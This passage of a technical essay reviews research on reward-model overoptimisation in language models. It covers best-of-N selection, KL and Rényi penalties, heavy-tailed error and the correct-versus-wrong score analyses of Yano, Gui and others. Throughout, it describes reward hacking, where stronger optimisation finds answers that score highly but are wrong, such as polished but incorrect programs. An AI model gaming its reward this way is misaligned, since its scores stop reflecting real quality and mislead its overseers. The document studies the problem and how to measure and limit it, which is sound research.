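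Zhang and colleagues also ran training experiments. They raised a small reward model's scores to powers of 6, 8 and 10, keeping their signs, which makes the tail heavy without changing the ranking. A larger reward model, not used in training, stood in for true value. Its score rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but rose and mostly levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. They saw a similar contrast when they trained a policy to produce nonsense token sequences that a reward model scored highly.

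This is encouraging but doesn't isolate the effect of the new penalty's shape. All the runs with powered scores used β = 1, and Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL. The same β therefore restrains the policy more, which may explain some of the stability. The stand-in for true value was also another reward model, with errors of its own.

### A limited score can still come from an average answer

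Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-N, unlike training with a KL penalty, avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart under their tail assumption. This is compatible with the earlier result that best-of-N with heavy-tailed error ends up no better in true value than a random pick, because their bound is on the score.

Best-of-N can't produce the low-KL construction, because it never makes any answer more than N times as likely as before. If scores are never negative, the winner's mean score is therefore at most N times the pool's, however heavy the tail. Moving far from the starting policy also requires a large N. Mroueh shows that the KL divergence of best-of-N is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, with equality when scores are continuous and no two answers have the same score. This bound is 0.19 nats for two draws, 3.6 for 100 and 12.8 for a million.

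Zhang and colleagues' bound on the mean score grows like (ln N)^(1/θ), but it doesn't show whether the winner is good. For example, an error with tail e^(−√x) meets their assumption with θ = 1/2. With this error in the half-good, half-bad pool, the winner's mean score is about 29 with 100 draws and 209 with a million, which is the slow growth they prove. But the winner is good 62% of the time with two draws, about 53% with 100 and 51% with a million. As the number of draws grows, the winner's true value returns to the pool average, as Gui and colleagues prove for every tail of this form with θ below 1.

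The Rényi penalty has the same limitation. At order 2, the best policy multiplies each answer's probability by the amount its score exceeds some cut-off, and drops answers below it. With the power-law error (1 + x)^(−3) in the half-good, half-bad pool, this gives:

| Order-2 budget in nats | Mean score | Good answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 75% |
| 1.4 | 2.7 | 82% |
| 5.8 | 13 | 61% |
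| 15 | 298 | 50.5% |

In the second row the cut-off is zero, so the policy chooses answers in proportion to their scores. Good answers score 1.5 on average and bad ones 0.5, so the policy chooses three good answers for every bad one. A larger budget raises the cut-off until the policy chooses among answers with extreme scores, where an answer's value makes little difference to whether it is chosen.

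The essay on the KL penalty suggests a related remedy, capping how much more likely any answer can become. It compares this to quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of the starting policy's answers, so no answer becomes more than 1/q times as likely. This is the same as selecting above a threshold, so with independent heavy-tailed error, a very small q brings the quality of the choice back to average. Someone still has to choose q, β or the Rényi budget, and the right value depends on how large and how heavy-tailed the errors are.

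## Choosing the best of many answers with a learned reward model

Best-of-N is easier to study with language models than in most other settings. Researchers can generate thousands of answers to one question, score them all with a reward model, and check every one if the question has a known answer. This lets them measure how the true value of the chosen answer changes with N instead of assuming an error distribution.

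### A reward model in place of human judges

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made the best-known early measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on the gold model's judgements of pairs of answers. They then optimised answers against a proxy and took the gold model's score as the true value.

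The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. They called this overoptimisation. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in gold score then roughly followed

- d·(α − β·d) for best-of-N,
- d·(α − β·ln d) for reinforcement learning,

with constants α and β fitted for each proxy. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at N = 100, for example, losing the whole gain would take about 5 million draws.

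Beyond that point the fitted curve falls below the starting model's level. Independent error can't make best-of-N worse than a random pick, so a real drop below that level would mean the error depends on value. However, the curve only describes the range over which the researchers fitted it. The gold model is also a neural network, and if it makes some of the same mistakes as the proxies, people would find more damage than its scores show.

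### Most measured scores look light-tailed

Kwa and colleagues wanted to know whether heavy-tailed error could explain such declines. They examined two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. Each scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat, which are closer to what a reward model would score in use.

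They compared the sorted scores with those expected from normal and exponential distributions. Pythia's scores for random text and Starling's scores for Llama's text both looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for random text were harder to classify. Their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, and one outlier could have been a sign of a heavy tail, but the data also fitted a light one. A separate search for text that Starling scores very highly found nothing extreme enough to suggest catastrophic Goodhart, although it covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

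### What a tail estimate can show

One of their tools was the Hill estimator, a standard way to measure a power-law tail. It divides each of the k highest scores by the (k+1)th highest and averages the logarithms of these ratios. If the tail is x^(−a), a score already above x₀ exceeds x₀·e^y with probability e^(−ay). The logarithms are then exponentially distributed with mean 1/a, so their average estimates 1/a.

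The estimator returns a number for any positive scores, even if their distribution has no power-law tail. The table shows its expected value for a sample of 30,000 draws from each of two distributions.

| Scores used | Power law, tail x^(−5) | Exponential, mean 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3,000 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Top 300 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Top 30 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Anyone looking only at the top 300 scores could easily mistake the exponential for a power law. The two differ in how the estimate changes as k shrinks, but when k is small, few scores are left and the estimate is noisy. For Starling on random text, the estimate was about 0.20 over part of the range and fluctuated elsewhere. On Llama's text it never levelled off, which gives no evidence of a power law.

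The Hill estimate also changes if we add a constant to every score, even though best-of-N would still choose the same answer. This is awkward because reward scores have no natural zero.

The earlier log-survival plot, which shows the logarithm of the share scoring above x, doesn't have this problem, because adding a constant to every score only shifts the curve sideways. But with 16,000 texts, we can expect it to include only one or two from the top 1 in 10,000. Pooling scores from many questions extends the plot further into the tail but can mislead. If some questions have more spread-out scores than others, the pooled scores can look heavy-tailed even though the scores for each question, which are the only ones best-of-N compares, are normal.

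A larger difficulty is that these methods measure the tail of the score U, while the theorems are about the error X. If value and error are independent, a light-tailed score does imply that large positive errors are light-tailed. To see this, let m be the median true value. At least half of all options are worth m or more, and any of these scores above t if its error exceeds t − m. Therefore

P(U > t) ≥ ½ · P(X > t − m),

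and a heavy-tailed error would make the score heavy-tailed too. The reverse doesn't hold, because a heavy-tailed score can come from heavy-tailed values.

If value and error are not independent, light-tailed scores do not imply light-tailed error. Suppose the visible quality of computer programs is normally distributed, but some programs contain a hidden security flaw whose harm has a power-law tail. A reward model that measures only visible quality gives normally distributed scores, but its error is the harm from the hidden flaw, which is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that value and error can both be heavy-tailed while the score is light-tailed, but they consider this unusual and treat light-tailed scores as strong evidence of light-tailed error.

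In this example, the heavy tail does no harm if the flaws are unrelated to visible quality, because selection then improves visible quality without changing the average damage from flaws. If more polished programs had worse hidden flaws, selection could do harm, and the scores would look the same.

### Why true value can fall with light tails

These measurements seem to conflict with the gold-model experiments. With independent, light-tailed error, harder optimisation shouldn't reduce true value, yet the gold score fell.

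Kwa and colleagues think this happens because the reward model's error depends on the answer's value. An answer with a large error may contain something that the reward model scores highly but people dislike, so searching for high scores also finds worse answers. They suggest trying to build reward models whose errors are independent of what people want, but don't say how.

They also mention that a better search might find a heavy tail in the open models, or that OpenAI's reward models might have heavy-tailed errors while the open ones don't. Their data can't rule out either possibility. But errors that depend on an answer's quality can cause the same failure without a heavy tail. A difference in spread is enough, as the earlier example with wider errors on worthless options showed. Researchers can test for such a difference by comparing how widely scores vary among correct answers and among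 wrong ones.

### Correct answers against wrong answers

Yano and colleagues analyze best-of-N by comparing the highest score among the correct answers with the highest score among the wrong ones. When the N answers include both kinds, best-of-N succeeds if the correct answers' top score is higher. They don't need to assume anything about how error relates to value, because each group's scores can follow any distribution.

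Going from one draw to two depends on ordinary comparisons. Let p be the share of correct answers and q the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one. Two draws give two correct answers with probability p² and one of each with probability 2p(1 − p), so the chance of choosing a correct answer changes by

p² + 2p(1 − p)·q − p = p(1 − p)(2q − 1).

Drawing a second answer and keeping the higher-scoring one improves accuracy if q, the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one, is above a half, and reduces accuracy if q is below a half. For very large N, the top-scoring answer comes from whichever group, correct or wrong, has the heavier upper tail of scores. Accuracy can therefore rise or fall with the second draw, and in either case the answer chosen at very large N can be correct or wrong, which gives four patterns. If scores in each group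 are normal, q is above a half when correct answers have the higher mean, and the top-scoring answer at very large N comes from the group with the wider spread.

| Higher mean score | Wider spread | Accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | rises throughout |
| Correct | Wrong | rises, then falls |
| Wrong | Correct | falls, then rises |
| Wrong | Wrong | falls throughout |

The second pattern is the one that Yano and colleagues call reward hacking. They estimate where wrong answers catch up by setting the two highest scores equal. The highest of N normal draws is roughly the mean plus √(2 ln N) standard deviations, which leads to

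N* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2·(difference in spreads)²) ).

When the means differ by 1, N* is about 7 if the spreads differ by 0.5, about 2,981 if they differ by 0.25, and about 80 trillion if they differ by 0.125. A small mistake in measuring the spreads can therefore change the estimate of N* enormously.

N* isn't the best number of draws, as Yano and colleagues note, although they report that it agrees well with the best N in their simulations. In the half-good, half-bad pool, suppose that correct answers' scores have standard deviation 1 and wrong answers' scores have 1.25. By direct calculation, the best N is about 30, where the top-scoring answer is correct 74% of the time. Accuracy falls to 63% at N = 2,981 and to 50% at about 50,000 draws. The rough formula for the highest score puts this crossover too early because it overstates how fast normal maxima grow.

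Even in favorable cases, an imperfect scorer makes the failure rate fall much more slowly as N grows. With a perfect checker, the failure rate is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially. If scores are normally distributed and correct answers' scores have r times the spread of wrong answers' scores, with r above 1, the failure rate falls roughly like N^(−(r² − 1)), apart from factors that change more slowly. With r = 1.25, it falls only about as fast as N^(−0.56).

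### Scores from six reward models

Yano and colleagues tested this on a public collection with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems covered mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Six reward models, all highly ranked on a standard benchmark, scored the answers, and the researchers simulated best-of-N from these fixed pools.

The average score statistics cover 18 combinations of reward model and answer set, drawn from three sets of mathematics answers. Correct answers had the higher mean in all 18, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. Both exceptions involved a 4-billion-parameter model from the Skywork series. The overall result is the rise-then-fall pattern, and it supports the explanation by dependence because the spread of scores differs between correct and wrong answers.

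The averages also show that the crossover could vary widely. For a reward model called RAMO on school mathematics, the formula gives an N* of about 22. For an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model on harder problems, the published averages give roughly a million, though rounding alone could change that estimate severalfold.

But variance measures spread at both ends of the distribution, and only the upper end can cause a wrong answer to be chosen. For answers written by Llama 3 8B, most score distributions had a longer lower tail. Part of the wider spread among wrong answers therefore comes from wrong answers with very low scores, which don't affect the choice.

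A normal distribution often fitted poorly too. For answers by Pythia 12B, RAMO's scores of correct answers passed a standard test for normality 47% of the time, but its scores of wrong answers passed only 5% of the time. Skewed distributions fitted better. The formula for N* requires normally distributed scores, although the contest between correct and wrong answers does not.

Average accuracy suggests that sampling more answers usually starts to do harm at a larger N than the variances imply. In 71% of the cases that Yano and colleagues examined, correct answers had the higher mean score and wrong answers had the wider spread of scores. Yet average accuracy kept rising up to N = 8,192 for the four reward models in the next table, because the gains on some problems were larger than the falls on others.

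### Stopping early without knowing the answers

Users don't know in advance which answers are correct, so Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that uses only the scores. After each new answer, the program fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores so far. It assumes that the group with the higher mean is correct and the other is wrong. After at least 32 draws, the program stops if the lower group has the wider spread and the number of answers drawn has reached the estimated N*.

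The table shows the results with a maximum of 8,192 draws. "Declining problems" are those on which Yano and colleagues found reward hacking.

| Reward model | All problems, no stopping | All problems, early stopping | Declining problems, no stopping | Declining problems, early stopping | Draws saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3 1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
| Skywork Qwen3 4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
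| Skywork Qwen3 8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B RM-RB2 | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

The rule saves a fifth to a third of the computation with almost no loss of overall accuracy. It does less to protect against reward hacking. With the smallest Skywork model, accuracy on the declining problems was 15.8% at 32 draws, so the rule recovers only about a third of what further drawing loses. A person can identify these problems only by checking the answers, and stopping at 32 draws on every problem would have lowered overall accuracy by almost five points.

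The rule can also mistake the wrong answers for the correct ones. If wrong answers have the higher mean but the narrower spread, more draws would eventually help, but the rule stops too early. This combination occurred in 1.4% of cases. Requiring the two means to differ by at least 1 point reduced that to 0.4%, while 57% of cases still met the condition for useful stopping.

### Simulations with known errors

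The simulations with Student-t errors described earlier are part of a larger set. Gui and colleagues simulated 162 settings by combining three distributions of true value, nine kinds of error and six correlations.

| True values | Rises, then clearly falls | Levels off or unclear | Still rising at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 24 | 10 | 20 |
| Half 0, half 1 | 28 | 19 | 7 |
| Normal | 17 | 6 | 31 |

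Independent normal errors never produced a clear fall. Falls were rarest when the true values were normal, because normal values have no upper limit, so some extreme scores can come from high true values instead of large errors.

The simulations also show how early a fall can begin. With evenly spread values and Student-t errors of tail exponent 2.5, the best N was 12 at a correlation of 0.5 and only 32 at a correlation of 0.95. For the half-good, half-bad pool, Gui and colleagues calculated that the best N was 5, 11 and 22 to 24 for tail exponents of 1, 3 and 5. Tripling the size of the errors from 1 to 3 reduced the benefit but barely changed the best N, which for errors this large depends mostly on the tail exponent.

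### A failure that depended on the format

In a controlled test on real answers, Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of the 500 competition mathematics problems in MATH-500 and to each of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Four reward models scored every answer twice, once with the question and once without it.

Only one of the 16 combinations clearly got worse at large N. When the reward model Tulu-3 8B scored the MATH-500 answers without the questions, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 6 points lower at N = 256. The answers it scored in the top 1% were correct less often than those in the whole pool.

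Removing the question also changed the format, because the answer now appeared as a message from the user instead of the usual reply from an assistant. The reward model may have failed because of this change rather than the missing question. Gui and colleagues therefore ran two more tests that kept the usual format. One replaced every question with a short placeholder, and the other paired each answer with the wrong question.

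| What Tulu saw | Correct answer outscores wrong one | Best N | Loss by N = 256 | Top 1% compared with whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | 64 | 0.5 points, unclear | +5.4 points |
| Answer only | 58% | 4 | 6.0 points | −3.1 points |
| Placeholder and answer | 70% | 96 | 0.8 points, unclear | +4.9 points |
| Wrong question and answer | 61% | 16 | 1.0 points, unclear | +2.3 points |

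The placeholder gave Tulu no more information about the question than the failing test did, but the clear decline disappeared. So the missing question alone can't explain the failure, and the unusual format may account for much of it. A preference for long answers doesn't explain it either, because the top-scoring answers in the failing test were shorter than the rest. They were also less likely to state a final answer in the expected form.

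This is close to extremal Goodhart, except that the unfamiliar part was how the answers were presented. A developer could accidentally cause the same fault with a small change to the software that passes answers to the reward model.

### Failures among 65 pairs of task and model

To see how common such failures are, Gui and colleagues used public data on 13 reward models and five tasks: mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, following instructions and writing short programs. Each question had 32 answers from one of four language models. For each of the 65 pairs of task and reward model, they compared the share of correct answers among the four top-scoring ones with the share among all 32.

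The top four did worse than average in six pairs, and all six involved the programming task, MBPP+.

| Reward model | Correct program outscores wrong one | Best N | Loss from best N to N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron 340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2 7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |
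| Starling 7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |

In most of these cases the scorer was poor to begin with, rather than a good one that failed when given more answers to choose from. In the last four rows, a wrong program usually outscores a correct one, so by the formula for two draws we would expect even best-of-two to make results worse. Of the 65 pairs, only Eurus on programming showed a statistically clear rise followed by a fall, and its rise ended at two draws.

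The wrong programs near the top looked more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer and were more likely to be valid code, include a description of the function and come with an explanation. They were less likely to contain examples or tests. Gui and colleagues warn that these are only associations, and the reward models may have been responding to something else.

The failures also depended on which language model wrote the programs. The four programs Eurus scored highest were correct 13 points more often than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, and 13 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku did. The other five reward models also helped or hurt depending on the language model. An N that is safe with one language model may therefore not be safe with another.

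The other 59 pairs could still fail at larger N, since each question had only 32 answers.

### Predicting failure and limiting N

Gui and colleagues also tested a simple remedy. They split each pair's questions in half. If the top four answers did worse than average in one half, they chose the N between 1 and 32 that worked best there and used it as a limit in the other half. Otherwise they kept N = 32. They then swapped the halves, which gave 130 tests.

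Limiting N raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points for the six bad pairs and 0.85 points over all 65 pairs. A softer rule, which picks among all 32 answers but favours higher-ranked ones, gained 9.2 and 0.68 points. For some of the bad pairs, the best limit was a single draw, which means not using the reward model at all.

A limit clearly helped in nine of the 130 tests. The researchers compared three ways of predicting which ones, by asking how often each measure would rate a random test where the limit helped as riskier than a random test where it didn't:

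- how often the top four answers were correct, compared with the average: 98%
- how often a correct answer outscores a wrong one: 97%
- how spread out the top scores are: 36%

The difference between the first two is too small to be reliable. This counts against the idea that ordinary accuracy tests can't detect the danger, at least for these models and for N up to 32. Measuring the top of the ranking also shows at what N the trouble starts. And a good accuracy figure doesn't rule out the danger, as the earlier simulation with wider errors on the worst options showed.

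The third measure uses only scores, without checking any answers, and did no better than guessing. Its uncertainty range is 13% to 59%.

### Selection rules that hold back

Other researchers have tried changing the selection rule instead of only limiting N. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf et al., 2025) studies cases where true value rises to a single peak and then falls as selection gets stronger. Its method, HedgeTune, uses answers of known quality to find how strongly to select. Like the limit on N that Gui and colleagues tested, HedgeTune needs new labelled data for each kind of task.

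Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, compare the benefit of more draws with the damage from reward-model errors. The balance depends partly on coverage, which is how readily the starting model produces good answers. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a bad one that the reward model greatly overrates. If one answer in ten is good, 22 draws give a 90% chance of at least one good answer and only a 2% chance of drawing an overrated one. If good answers are also one in 1,000, a 90% chance of finding one takes about 2,300 draws, and the chance of drawing an overrated answer is then 90% too. Huang and colleagues propose a more cautious rule, InferenceTimePessimism, which is designed not to get worse as the number of draws grows.

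*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses a Hill estimate to measure how heavy the tail of the scores is, then selects strongly if the tail looks light and more cautiously if it looks heavy. The method doesn't require anyone to check answers, so it is much easier to use on open-ended questions.

However, Best-of-Tails relies on the scores to locate the errors. Yano and colleagues note that best-of-N can keep improving even with heavy-tailed scores, provided that correct answers produce the tail. Caution would then give up some of the best answers. Best-of-N can also fail when scores are light-tailed, for example when the scores of wrong answers are normally distributed with a wider spread than those of correct answers. Score spread predicted failures poorly, which is another reason for doubt, but that result didn't test Best-of-Tails. Gui and colleagues couldn't test the method because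 it needs scores on a fixed scale, which their public data lacked.
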